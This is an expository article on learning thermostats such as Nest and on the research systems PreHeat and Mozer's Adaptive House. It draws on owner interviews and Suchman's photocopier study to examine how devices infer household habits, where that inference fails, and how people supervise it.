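# Learning thermostats, home automation and software agents that act on inferred habits

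## How thermostats and home rules anticipate a household

A learning thermostat controls a home's heating or cooling on a schedule it builds from the residents' behaviour. It is a form of home automation, in which lights, locks, heaters and appliances act on clocks, sensors or stored instructions without anyone pressing a switch each time. *The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, where a computer ran the lights, heating, ventilation and hot water by predicting what the residents would want. The Nest Learning Thermostat, now a Google product, went on sale in October 2011 for US$249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) calls it the first thermostat with machine learning to reach the American mass market.

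Devices like these act on inferred habits, which are regularities that a system finds in a person's behaviour and treats as what the person wants. Software agents, which are programs that act for a person in digital services and today usually use a language model, can do the same. They can infer habits from a log of past bookings much as a thermostat does from a log of dial turns. Thermostats have a longer history in people's homes, with mixed results. Most of the Nest owners whom Yang and Newman interviewed were satisfied with the device, but many disliked its learning. The reasons begin with what the devices compute and what data they use.

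### Setpoints, setbacks and the slow house

A thermostat's setpoint is the temperature it is set to hold. The thermostat switches the furnace, boiler or air conditioner on and off to keep the room within a narrow range of it. A setback is a setpoint that saves energy while people are out or asleep, lower than usual in winter and higher in summer. A schedule is a timetable of setpoints and setbacks. Iyengar, Kalra and colleagues, in *iProgram* (2015), write the schedule as a function S(t) that gives the desired temperature at each time t. It repeats every 24 hours on the simplest programmable thermostats and every 168 hours on those with a separate programme for each day of the week.

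A hold suspends the thermostat's schedule. A permanent hold keeps one temperature until somebody changes it, while a temporary hold lasts only until the next entry in the schedule. Nest thermostats use both, according to Google's help page *How Nest thermostats learn*. On its first day, the Nest Learning Thermostat keeps a new setting until someone changes it; with learning switched off, a turn of the dial lasts until the next scheduled change. A manual change that replaces an automated setting is called an override. A permanent hold turns a programmable thermostat back into a manual one. Nest Labs' white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) cites several studies in which households ran programmable thermostats this way, possibly with no net savings. Nest had an obvious interest in this point, but it did not conduct the studies itself.

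A thermostat that turns the heat up only when someone arrives can take more than an hour to warm the house. For *Home Heating Using GPS-Based Arrival Prediction*, Scott, Krumm and colleagues (2009) put temperature loggers on the furnace, near the thermostat and outdoors at 13 homes around Redmond, Washington, for two weeks. When the furnace ran without a break until the house reached its setpoint, the median run lasted 88 minutes. The average American commute at the time took 24.3 minutes, so even a person who turned on the heating by phone when leaving work would have come home to a cold house. The sample was small and drawn from Microsoft employees, and four of the homes held a constant temperature and gave no usable heating periods. In the same local weather, the slowest house took 3.8 times as long as the fastest to gain a degree, so no single head start suits every home.

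Starting the heating late can waste energy as well as reduce comfort. Lu, Sookoor and colleagues (2010), in *The Smart Thermostat*, tested a house with a heat pump and a backup electric heater. The heat pump's most efficient stage took about 15 minutes to warm the house by 1°F, or two hours to recover from a typical setback of 8°F. The electric heater was much faster but used far more energy per degree. A system that starts late therefore tends to rely on the electric heater.

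A house also cools slowly, so the heating can go off before people leave. Ellis, Scott and colleagues (2012), in *EarlyOff*, estimated that this could save at most 4 to 12 percent of the gas in five homes, even if the system knew every departure in advance.

Iyengar and colleagues name two kinds of error that any such system can make. Miss time is time when people are at home and the house is not at the right temperature. Waste time is time when the house is heated or cooled and nobody is there. A system can eliminate miss time by never using a setback, or waste time by never heating or cooling, but keeping both low at once is difficult.

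To warm a home on time, a thermostat needs an estimate of how long heating will take and the times when people want warmth. A Nest feature called Early-On estimates the heating time from the weather and how quickly the home has warmed before. If the schedule is set for 70°F at 7:00, it may start the furnace at 6:00. Designers have used three methods to determine when people want warmth. With a trigger-action rule, an instruction of the form "if this happens, do that", the person who writes the rule decides. Learning from adjustments infers the times from how people change the dial, and occupancy prediction infers them from a record of when people were at home. Products mix these methods. The Nest, for example, combines a learned schedule with what amounts to a rule about absence.

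### Rules, and why most of them react

"If nobody has moved for an hour, lower the setpoint to 18°C" is a trigger-action rule. A user can write such a rule or a system can propose one. The rule involves no inference about habits, so its behaviour is easy to describe, although people often misread what a set of rules will do. Trigger-action rules are a problem for heating because they usually respond to something that has already happened.

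Lu and colleagues recorded a house with a commercial thermostat of this reactive kind, which switched to a setback temperature when its motion and door sensors had detected no activity for long enough. The residents left at about 9:30 in the morning, and the heating ran until 10:30. A shorter delay would have saved energy but risked turning down the heat while someone was sitting still at home. When the residents came back shortly after 1 p.m., the system started the efficient heat pump, then switched to the auxiliary heater because the temperature was rising too slowly. When the researchers simulated this approach with sensor data from eight homes, it saved an average of 6.8 percent of energy, but four of the homes used more.

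Their own design reached 28 percent in the same simulation. Every five minutes, it used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating a state that no sensor measures directly, to judge whether the residents were away, active or asleep. It also used past arrivals to choose when to preheat, picking the time that would have wasted the least energy on average. The occupancy records were real, but the energy figures came from a computer model of one house, so the difference between the two designs is better evidence than either percentage.

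Auto-Away, the Nest feature that applies a setback when the home seems empty, also began as a reactive rule. In the version that Yang and Newman describe, a motion sensor inside the wall unit detected movement in front of it. After about two hours without movement, the thermostat switched to a temperature that the user had set for an empty home. Users could also choose "Away" by hand. The two-hour wait makes the same compromise as the shorter, one-hour delay in the reactive house. An empty home stays heated for two hours after everyone leaves, and a person who spends the afternoon in a back room counts as absent. According to Google, the Away setting overrides the regular schedule, so the setback can still apply when the sensor misses someone, even if the thermostat has learned the schedule perfectly.

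A rule can anticipate an arrival if its trigger comes beforehand. The simplest trigger is a clock time. Gupta, Intille and Larson at MIT proposed distance: track the residents by GPS, and never let the house get so cold that it could not warm up in the time they would need to travel home. This guarantees a warm arrival but limits how far the house can cool. Scott, Brush and colleagues, in *PreHeat* (2011), measured warming rates of 1.5 to 3°C an hour in five homes. For a person 24 minutes away, a house like these could drop only 0.6 to 1.2°C below its setpoint, and would have to stay there all day. The MIT group found better efficiency only for people 90 minutes or more from home. The rule fails to save energy on shorter trips because it prepares for a return at every moment, including ten in the morning on a working day, when nobody ever comes back. A record of past behaviour could rule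 out such a return.

### Auto-Schedule: learning from the dial

Nest's Auto-Schedule feature uses people's temperature adjustments to build a learned schedule, a timetable of setpoints derived from past behaviour. Two of its principles came from trials before the launch. In one, Nest Labs lowered the temperature to levels users had never chosen, assuming they wanted to save energy, and the users were unhappy. The company also tried shipping a default schedule. Users resisted it, over-adjusted, and ended up with schedules that wasted more energy than if they had started with none.

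So Auto-Schedule started empty, and it would use only temperatures that somebody in the home had selected. Every adjustment counted as a statement of preference for that temperature at that time and on that day of the week. (Nest later softened the first principle: buyers of a cheaper model, the Thermostat E, can start from a preprogrammed schedule and let the learning modify it.)

In November 2014 Nest Labs released a redesign, Enhanced Auto-Schedule, that used more evidence, including room temperature and whether anyone was at home. It also began to count the absence of adjustments, which the company interprets as satisfaction with the current temperature. That interpretation is sensible when a person is awake, at home and aware of the thermostat. It is weaker when the person is asleep, has put on a sweater instead, or has given up trying to correct the device. Checking whether anyone is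 home rules out an empty house as the reason for the lack of adjustments, but not these other reasons.

The redesign also responded better to changes in a user's preferences after the first few weeks. In Nest's example, a user installed the thermostat in mid-December, preferred 72°F at 9 a.m., and some weeks later began turning it down to 69°F. The old algorithm would have missed the change, but the new one moved the 9 a.m. setpoint to 69°F. Households in the company's own trial adjusted the new version slightly less often than the old.

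According to Google, its thermostat adds a temperature chosen on the first day straight to the schedule. After about a week, it becomes less sensitive and learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes. The first switch from heating to cooling starts another sensitive week, because the thermostat keeps a separate schedule for each mode. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* adds that Auto-Schedule doesn't change entries that a user has typed directly into the schedule. A schedule edit is therefore only an instruction, while turning the dial is both an instruction for now and evidence about what the user will want later.

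In a Nest patent, *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller*, Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues (2014) claim a method in which the controller records adjustments over a monitoring period and overlays them on the existing schedule. It groups events that are close together in time, then replaces each group with zero, one or two setpoints, depending on whether it detects a trend. Several quick turns of the dial can therefore become a single entry. The controller then copies the result to related days and applies rules that delete or move entries where the copies conflict with existing ones.

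A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what it shipped. Nest has never published the full algorithm. Google describes it as "a series of algorithms and weighted pattern-recognition" but leaves out the weights, which matter. Nest Labs says that the 2014 version gives more weight than its predecessor to changes in the energy-saving direction. Each temperature in the schedule is still one that somebody picked, but the algorithm sets how long a setback lasts and how many days it covers. In the company's own examples, the redesign produced longer setbacks from the same kind of dial turns.

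Once a learned schedule is running, people also adjust the temperature partly in reaction to it, so the data no longer show what they would have chosen unprompted. Nest encountered this problem when it tested the redesign. To get cleaner data, it simulated its algorithms on dial turns from households that had switched Auto-Schedule off soon after installation.

### PreHeat: predicting who will be home

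PreHeat, a research system from Microsoft, predicted when its users would be present. They gave it a setpoint, and it did not try to learn which temperature they liked. Scott and colleagues published the method in enough detail to follow step by step.

1. Divide each day into 15-minute slots. Write 1 for a slot in which anyone was present and 0 for a slot in which nobody was.
2. Take today's record from midnight to now and compare it with the same hours of every past day, counting the slots that differ. (This count is the Hamming distance.) Weekdays are compared only with weekdays, and weekends with weekends. Four hours from the previous evening go in as well, so that the early morning has something to match on.
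3. Keep the five past days with the fewest differences.
4. For each later slot today, average the five days' entries. If somebody was home at 17:30 on three of the five, the probability for 17:30 is 0.6.
5. Treat any slot with a probability above one half as occupied.
6. Look up to three hours ahead and work out whether heating must start now. A house that warms at 3°C an hour needs 40 minutes to go from 20 to 22°C, so if people are due in an hour, the furnace can wait another 20 minutes.

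As a formula, with $o_i(t)$ standing for the 0 or 1 on past day $i$ and $N$ for the five closest days, the predicted probability that somebody will be home at time $t$ is

$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in N} o_i(t).$$

The method updates its forecast during the day rather than assuming a fixed schedule for each weekday. If a parent stays home with a sick child, the morning's slots begin to resemble those of other days at home, and the afternoon forecast changes accordingly. A household keen to save could raise the threshold above one half, so that heating requires more certainty, and one that hates the cold could lower it.

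Scott and colleagues tested PreHeat in three American and two British homes for an average of 61 days per home, alternating it daily with an ordinary heating schedule. Radio tags on the adults' keys recorded presence in the American homes, and motion sensors recorded it in each room of the British homes. In the American homes, PreHeat cut miss time by 84 to 92 percent while using roughly the same amount of gas. In the British homes, it cut miss time by 38 and 60 percent and gas use by 8 and 18 percent, partly because it heated each room separately. When people returned after more than an hour away, PreHeat had already begun heating in 45 percent of cases. In another 36 percent, the space was still warm enough, so a purely reactive system would have done just as well.

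The homes in the trial belonged to the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers therefore avoided collecting opinions, so the trial gives little evidence of how other people would experience PreHeat. Prediction accuracy also makes the system look better than it was. The home with the highest accuracy, 86 percent at 90 minutes' notice, was occupied for 89 percent of the day, and PreHeat wrongly predicted that someone would be home for 93 percent of the times when it would be empty.

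Overrides give a more direct sign that the forecasts worked. Residents asked 23 times for heat that the system was not supplying, and 21 of those requests came on days when the fixed schedule controlled the heating. The other two resulted from faulty data about who was home. In one case a resident had left her tag in the car, and in the other a guest had no tag.

### Mozer's house: putting a price on discomfort

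PreHeat's threshold hides a judgment about how much cold is worth how much gas. Mozer's Adaptive House made that judgment explicit. Its control system, ACHE (for "adaptive control of home environments"), looked for the way of running the house with the lowest expected average cost:

$$J(t_0) = E\left[\lim_{\kappa \to \infty} \frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+\kappa} \big(d(x_t) + e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

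Here $t_0$ is the present and $\kappa$ is the number of time steps ahead. The state of the house at time $t$, including its temperature and whether anyone is in, is $x_t$, and $d(x_t)$ is the penalty for the discomfort it causes. The control decision, such as running the furnace, is $u_t$, and $e(u_t)$ is the cost of the energy it uses. $E$ is an average over possible futures, since nobody knows exactly when the residents will come home.

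The two costs can be added only if they share a unit, and Mozer chose dollars. Energy already has a price. He treated overrides as the sign of discomfort and converted them at what he called a misery-to-dollars rate. A companion paper on the heating alone, Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier's *The Neurothermostat*, bases the rate on lost work. If a resident loses one to three hours of productivity during a day in a house 5°C too cold, and an hour is worth $28, the discomfort cost for that day is $28 to $84. When the house is empty, the discomfort cost is zero at any temperature.

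A furnace takes time to warm a house, so the controller has to plan ahead. In the simulations, it evaluated the possible sequences of "on" and "off" over the next 120 minutes, in ten-minute steps, and weighted the discomfort of each by the predicted chance that somebody would be home. It then carried out the first step of the cheapest sequence and repeated the process. Mozer and colleagues compared it with simpler policies using eight months of occupancy data from the house's single resident.

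| Heating policy | Mean daily cost, one hour of work lost | Mean daily cost, three hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5°C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5°C when occupied, 18°C when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Setback timed to average departures and returns | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The occupancy-triggered policy has a lower total than constant heating when discomfort has a low weight, and a higher one when the weight is high, as one would expect in a house that warms slowly. The Neurothermostat has the lowest total in both cases. But the house was simulated, and the controller had an exact model of its thermal behaviour. The totals also combine discomfort with energy use, so a lower total does not necessarily mean a lower gas bill.

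Scott and colleagues object to putting energy use and discomfort in a common currency. A room two degrees too cold is not simply twice as bad as a room one degree too cold, and tolerance varies from person to person and from month to month in the same person. They therefore reported gas and miss time separately. The objection is fair, but any controller must balance the two somehow, and Mozer's formula at least makes the exchange rate explicit, so a resident could dispute it.

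Mozer's lighting controller used overrides as its only measure of discomfort. It began by leaving a light off. If the resident switched it on, the controller chose the lowest intensity the next time and went higher only after further corrections, so it settled within three or four visits to the room. Occasionally it tried a dimmer setting than the one it estimated was best, and treated that setting as acceptable if the resident did not override it. Nest also adopted the assumption in 2014 that a setting is acceptable if nobody overrides it, but without these deliberate trials.

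### A guest and a new routine

A learned schedule should not include one-off adjustments, which people make for passing reasons, but a learning system has trouble leaving them out.

Two households keep their living rooms at 20°C in the evening. From Monday to Thursday, someone in each home turns the thermostat up to 23°C every day. One household has a guest who feels the cold and leaves on Friday morning. In the other, someone has taken a job that means sitting at a desk every evening, and will keep wanting 23°C. Each thermostat adopts a new evening setting after k matching days in a row and drops it after k days of matching corrections.

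| k | Guest: evenings changed by hand during the stay | Guest: evenings that start at 23°C after the guest has gone | New routine: evenings changed by hand before the thermostat adopts 23°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 14 | 4 | 0 | 14 |

If k is 4 or less, the thermostat learns the guest's preferred temperature. At exactly 4, it starts using that temperature on the first evening after the guest leaves. Raising k to 5 prevents this for the current guest, but not for one who stays a day longer. Raising it to 14 prevents it for almost any guest, but the person with the new job then has to turn the dial every evening for two weeks.

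The table makes small values of k look better than they are, because it assumes that the first household corrects the thermostat every evening until the old setting returns. People who don't notice the extra three degrees, or don't bother to correct them, will keep paying for them. If the device also treats the lack of a correction as approval, each uncorrected evening adds to the evidence for 23°C.

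On Thursday night the two logs hold the same four entries, so even a more sophisticated method would have to treat the two homes alike if it used only the log. The homes differ in why the setting was changed, which the log does not record. The method could assume, for instance, that visits are more common than new jobs and treat every such change as a visit, but it would then be wrong about everyone with a new job.

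Google's disclosed threshold for changing the schedule is at the low end: one adjustment in the first week and two afterwards. Google says similar changes on two consecutive weekdays alter all five weekdays, changes on two consecutive Mondays alter every Monday, and changes on a Friday and Saturday alter all seven days. A guest who arrives on a Friday could therefore change the whole week's schedule by Sunday. Something similar happened to an owner in Yang and Newman's study. He turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, and his Nest, an early version, treated the change as a daily preference.

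A person has to supply the missing reason, and newer Nest software can allow for that. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes two settings for Smart Schedule, which replaces Auto-Schedule on the fourth-generation thermostat. On "Automatic", the thermostat changes the schedule by itself. On "Suggestions", it waits for somebody to approve the changes, and that person knows whether the guest has gone home.

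## Interviews and diaries from Nest households

Yang and Newman began interviewing Nest owners in February 2012, four months after the thermostat went on sale. By September they had spoken to 23 people in 19 American households. The interviews averaged 45 minutes and covered people's old thermostats, their experience of the Nest and how they thought it worked. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting who came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and what they thought of its behaviour. Once a week the diarists uploaded screenshots of the schedule and of the Energy History, a display of when the heating or cooling had run, so the researchers could compare the diaries with what the thermostat had done. For the other nine households, they relied on people's own accounts.

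The sample leaned heavily towards enthusiasts. The researchers recruited by email, Facebook and Twitter, and wrote to people who had posted publicly about their Nest. In each household they interviewed the person in charge of the thermostat, usually whoever had bought it. Of these 19 people, 18 were men and 12 designed or built software, websites or interfaces for a living. Only four other household members took part. People like these are more likely than most to enjoy a clever thermostat and to work out how it behaves, so their satisfaction may overstate what an average buyer would feel, while their confusion is harder to dismiss. Some also played with the new thermostat for fun, which gave it more adjustments to learn from than an ordinary household would. Eight of the ten diarists had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when they started writing, so the diaries mostly cover the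 period when its schedule was changing fastest.

### Better than the old thermostat

Most of the owners liked the Nest, largely because they had disliked their old thermostats. An office manager in Texas had found hers so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it. With the Nest, she could see on her phone that the air conditioning was running in a house that would be empty for the next five hours, and adjust it. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) gives more examples from the same interviews. One man had owned a $20 programmable thermostat for four years without ever programming it. With the Nest, he treated the schedule almost as a game, looking for a day when he could save a little more energy. A couple in California no longer had to phone their housekeeper to ask whether she had reset the temperature after cleaning.

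The Energy History was popular too. A web designer in Michigan saw in it that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setpoint by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. Cooler weather could account for part of the drop, but the display had prompted him to make the change, and he accepted being slightly less comfortable because he had made the decision himself.

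A thermostat with the same dial, apps and history, but with a schedule that people typed in instead of one it learned, would have pleased these owners in the same ways. Yang and Newman conclude that any energy savings came from owners who paid attention, and they credit little to Auto-Schedule or Auto-Away. They relied on what owners told them and did not measure savings, and many owners could not tell whether they had saved anything. The study also had no comparison group of Nest owners with the learning switched off. Yang and colleagues ran a separate diary study of 16 people with ordinary thermostats, but those devices differed from the Nest in almost every respect, so the comparison cannot isolate what the learning added.

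### Where the learning went wrong

The man who turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter was a software designer in California. In February 2012 he told the researchers that the Nest seemed to understand what he found comfortable, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His household didn't "live by the clock", and the device could only build a timetable. His daughter's visit was one example of this wider problem. He said he could not train the Nest "to make different assumptions", and he felt that he had lost control. Losing the sense of control, a person's feeling that they and not the system determine what happens, is psychologically a separate complaint from being too hot or too cold. Yang and Newman found that owners who actively adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble with the learning. Those owners gave the device the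 most data, but much of it consisted of one-off adjustments.

An interaction designer in Michigan had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant". This owner set it to 75°F in the evening and wanted it to stay there for at least the rest of the night, but the temperature setting changed, probably because the next entry in the schedule replaced it, as happens with any temporary hold. The Nest seemed to give the designer's turn of the dial too little weight, whereas the Californian thought it learned from one too readily. Turning the dial sets a temperature but doesn't show whether the owner wants it for tonight, for every night, or until the daughter goes home. Making the algorithm more or less sensitive would have helped one of these owners but made the problem worse for the other.

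Auto-Away also caused trouble for a software developer who lived alone in Arizona. He wrote in his diary one afternoon that the house had been getting warmer while he worked. At 2:10 p.m. he checked the thermostat and found it at about 80°F, because the device had treated the house as empty. He set it back to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off. He wasn't certain this had solved the problem, so for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour so that the sensor would register him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted switching Auto-Away off, but left it off because he suspected it would misfire again.

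More often in the diaries, Auto-Away missed a real absence. In four of the ten households, the cooling sometimes continued after everybody had gone out. The designer with the "arrogant" thermostat found, two months after installing it, that Auto-Away had not worked for several days in the hottest week, and made a schedule to stop it cooling the house during the day. An optometrist in Texas noticed the same fault. In the first weeks, Auto-Away had come on while he and his wife were at home, and he thought they had taught it to stop by pressing the dial to cancel it too often. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting people.

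The optometrist's first explanation was a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. It was a sensible guess about a device sold as a learning thermostat, but Auto-Away was a motion sensor with a timer, so there may have been nothing for him to teach. Mistaken mental models matter because people act on them. While he thought his own button presses were the cause, he had no reason to check where the thermostat hung.

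A software designer in Minnesota found that his Nest schedule had filled up with temporary changes, so he deleted them. After that, the Nest stopped adding to the schedule, and every entry on it was one he had typed in himself. He never found out why, and thought it was "probably my fault". The 2012 version may already have left hand-typed entries alone, as Google says Auto-Schedule does now. If so, he had stopped the learning by clearing and retyping his schedule. This was a reasonable correction, and the device gave no indication that it would have that effect.

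Other owners had more basic questions. One man could not tell whether the Nest had finished learning. He complained that the sparse instructions required trust, "perhaps before trust is earned", and concluded that typing in a schedule would be easier. Another man wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse the Nest, and how it combined adjustments from three people.

Several owners had also expected the device to work out a sensible, efficient schedule, and were disappointed to find that it had stored their adjustments more or less as they had made them. Yang and Newman point out that people mostly adjust a thermostat for comfort, so a schedule built from adjustments will favour comfort as well. The remote control probably made this worse. Many owners used it more at home than away, and one kept an iPad by the bed so that he could turn up the heat without getting up.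 That was one of the Nest's best-liked features, and it fed Auto-Schedule with exactly the kind of adjustment that costs energy. The same man joked that playing with the Nest might have cost him an extra $300. (Studies that measured energy use across many homes are better placed to say whether owners like him saved or lost.)

### Rationing, erasing and supervising

Owners generally responded by changing how they used the thermostat, and few switched the learning off. The Minnesota designer had adjusted his constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Whether the adjustments he withheld were one-offs or reflected real preferences, he had begun to choose his inputs for their effect on the algorithm. That undermines the assumption behind Auto-Schedule that an adjustment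 shows what somebody wants at that moment.

Other people edited the schedules their thermostats had learned. One removed many small temperature changes. A diarist in Michigan found a learned schedule three days after installing his Nest and rewrote it three days later. A professor in Colorado made a schedule by hand from the start because he did not want the device to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it when they went out. The study includes few views from other household members, which might have differed, because only the main user gave an interview in 15 of the 19 households. When a user said the thermostat had learned the wrong things from "other people", the study usually lacks those people's accounts.

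The most common response was to check the schedule now and then for anything odd and delete unwanted entries. A sales manager in Texas could see from the schedule that he had set 75°F on Wednesday himself, and that the thermostat had then copied the setting to Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. He changed any copy he disagreed with. Yang and colleagues describe this monitoring as a new task that the Nest created, although people buy the device to avoid programming. It was still quicker than programming an old thermostat, and most owners who did it kept the learning on, provided that it did not drastically change what they had entered.

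The number of people satisfied with the learning is less clear than the paper suggests. Yang and Newman list nine participants who said that the Nest remembered their settings "well enough" and eight who found that the learning worked poorly. They describe the nine as more than half of the participants, but nine is only 39 percent of the 23 participants, and a majority only of the 17 on the two lists. The other six include the professor who bypassed the learning and a marketing consultant in Washington who had abandoned the Nest. Each list includes both members of one couple, so the count by household is eight to seven.

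These owners seem to have split about evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or a constant temperature, so the learning worked best in homes where a person could have written the schedule in a few minutes. It still has some value there, because many people never write one.

### Suchman's photocopier

Yang and Newman trace the failures to two limits that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had identified a generation earlier. A machine has access to only a small part of what a person is doing and the circumstances, and the person has difficulty recognising how limited that access is. Suchman (1985) reached this view, set out in *Plans and Situated Actions*, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto by studying people as they used a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system displayed instructions one step at a time and used sensors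 to tell when each step was complete.

In one of her cases, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. They assumed they had to copy each page separately, as on older machines, but on this copier the user was supposed to load all the pages at once.

| What the users were doing | What the copier could detect | What the copier did next |
|---|---|---|
| Loading page one of three | Paper in the document handler | Displayed the instruction to press Start |
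| Pressing Start to copy page one | Start pressed | Made four copies and displayed the instruction to remove the originals |
| Replacing page one with page two, ready for the next round | An original taken out, then an original in the handler | Displayed the instruction to remove the originals again |

At that point the users were waiting for the copier, and the copier was waiting for them. The mistake had happened in the first row, but it went unnoticed because the sensors responded to one sheet just as they would have to three. The users took each new instruction as confirmation that their last step had been right, as people do in conversation. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" A bystander who knew the copier would have understood the problem from that question, but the copier could not register it. Suchman calls this kind of error a garden path. By the time the users notice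 that something is wrong, its source is hard to reconstruct.

She also describes false alarms, in which the machine is working correctly but the user concludes that it has failed. Two people who wanted five copies of a bound document saw only one copy come out and thought something had gone wrong, but the copier was making an unbound master from which it would later make the five copies. The developer in Arizona was in a similar position when he kept walking past a sensor he had already disabled, unable to tell that the problem was solved.

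The Nest thermostat can register that someone has turned its dial, but not the reason, such as a daughter who dislikes the heat. Yang and Newman argue that more sensors and better models would still leave a gap, because some behaviour is unpredictable, preferences change, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They admit that this first version was crude. Its schedule learning took account only of changes to the controls, not of who was at home, the weather outside, humidity or sunshine, and it gave people no convenient way to mark which inputs it should remember.

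The interviews cannot test that argument, since everyone in the study had an early Nest and none tried a version with more extensive sensing. The individual cases do help separate the problems engineers could fix from those they could not. Auto-Away's mistakes look like an ordinary sensing problem. A detector in the room where the Arizona developer was working would have kept his air conditioning on. But even a perfect record of who was in each room would not show how many nights a person wanted 75°F.

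### Letting people supply the reason

Thermostats don't interest people much, so it is hard to get them to explain their adjustments. Yang and Newman doubt that people would accept a special training period or regularly rate the device's decisions, many of which go unnoticed. They suggest exception flagging, in which the system learns from adjustments by default and people mark only the ones it should ignore. For example, the Californian could have turned the temperature down for his daughter and flagged the change as temporary.

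Exception flagging would be easy to build, but Yang and Newman worry that people may not know at the time that an adjustment is exceptional. A guest may stay longer than planned, and a warm evening may turn out to be the start of a warm month. Exceptions may be easier to identify in retrospect, but Yang and Newman do not know when or how a device should ask people to look back. The interviews suggest two further difficulties. Flagging assumes that exceptions are rare, but they are common in a household without a regular schedule, so the Californian might have had to flag most of his adjustments. A flag also would not have helped the owner of the "arrogant" Nest, who wanted an adjustment to last longer.

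A second proposal, from Yang and Newman, is incidental intelligibility, which means placing small pieces of explanation inside tasks that people are already doing. Earlier research on making systems intelligible had concentrated on explanations that users could ask for, but Nest owners rarely wanted one until something had gone wrong, and by then they had often formed a mistaken mental model of the thermostat. Yang and Newman do not design an example, but the Nest's schedule came close to being one. The Texan sales manager opened it to check his settings and learned in passing that the thermostat copies a weekday adjustment to other weekdays.

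The authors caution that people may not value the understanding this idea would give them, because each explanation takes a little attention now and only prevents trouble later. They justify the idea partly by what they had seen owners do with a partial grasp of the device. The Minnesota designer believed simply that Auto-Schedule memorised whatever he did, and that was enough to help him find a better way to use it.

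Both proposals need people to stay involved, so Yang and Newman add constrained engagement, meaning that a system should draw occasional, thoughtful input from its users without overwhelming them. A household might one day have dozens or even hundreds of smart devices, and could not give each the attention that these owners gave a new thermostat. They think the Nest "got it mostly right" on engagement, because its attractive design and interesting history display made people want to look at it. But they warn against applying their findings blindly to lighting, security or entertainment, and they noticed that owners lost interest in the Nest once the schedule settled down.

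Nobody built or tested these designs as part of the study. Yang and Newman had also proposed their general direction before collecting most of the data. Their workshop paper *Living with an intelligent thermostat* (2012), written after six interviews and one diary study, called for better intelligibility and a better way to give the system deliberate input. The later interviews added cases and detail, but they did not independently test these ideas.

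### After the novelty wore off

In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues went back to nine of the original households and interviewed 15 people, two of whom had not taken part before. The households had by then lived with the Nest for 12 to 21 months. Participants sent in current screenshots of their schedule and Energy History before the interview.

Most had stopped looking at either. Many could not remember when they had last checked, and some had not done so for over six months. Only two people said explicitly that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy. The man who had treated the schedule almost as a game no longer looked at it, and said the thermostat had "faded into the background". That is a good result for someone who wants a comfortable house and an easy life, since the schedules had settled, the temperatures were acceptable, and nobody had to do anything.

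The interviewers then asked people to look at their own screenshots, which showed that in four of the nine households the Nest was not doing what its owners believed. The Arizona developer, who had said that he didn't need to "babysit" it, saw that his air conditioning had been running through weekends when he was away. His schedule let the house warm to 85°F on an ordinary working day, but the Away temperature was 80°F. When he set the thermostat to Away for a weekend to save energy, he was cooling the house more than the schedule would have. He thought he had not changed the Away temperature since installing the device.

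The optometrist and his wife had gone away on a Friday. He had checked on his phone that the Nest was in Away mode and assumed it would stay there, but the Energy History showed that it had cooled the empty house during the weekend. He did not know why. A woman in California explained that the Nest sensed when her family was at home and adjusted to the temperatures they liked at different times of day. Her husband then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule, although its learning was switched on. Neither of them had noticed. The optometrist and the California couple had been among the nine people who said in 2012 that the Nest remembered their settings well enough. That may have been true then, but their later surprise shows that a satisfied owner's report can be weak evidence of what a thermostat is doing.

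Only one of these three cases clearly involves a failure to learn. The Arizona thermostat was following its settings exactly. In all three cases, nobody was made uncomfortable. People complain within hours if a house gets too hot while they are working in it, but keeping an empty house too cool only raises the bill slightly. The photocopier's users at least became suspicious when the machine did nothing for too long, but a thermostat is silent almost all the time, so people have no reason to suspect a problem when it is silent.

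An aerial photographer in Michigan trusted his thermostat even though he had not looked at its schedule or history for about a year. "I just have faith in it," he said, and when the interviewers asked why, he answered that it was computerised and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it. He had taken features of the product's design as evidence that it was working. The features that had drawn people's attention to the thermostat in the first months now gave them a reason to stop checking it.

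Four in nine is not a reliable general failure rate, because the households were volunteers from an already unusual sample and ten of the original 19 did not return. The researchers also did not calculate how much energy the errors wasted. Inattention is common with ordinary thermostats too. In the separate diary study, one woman forgot to turn her heating back up from 64 to 70°F, and realised only after her husband came home and remarked on the cold two days in a row. Another participant reviewed her programmed schedule twice a year, before winter and before summer. The Nest's owners had slipped back towards normal behaviour, but they also believed that the device was making up for their absence. Owners who have to do everything by hand have less reason to believe that.

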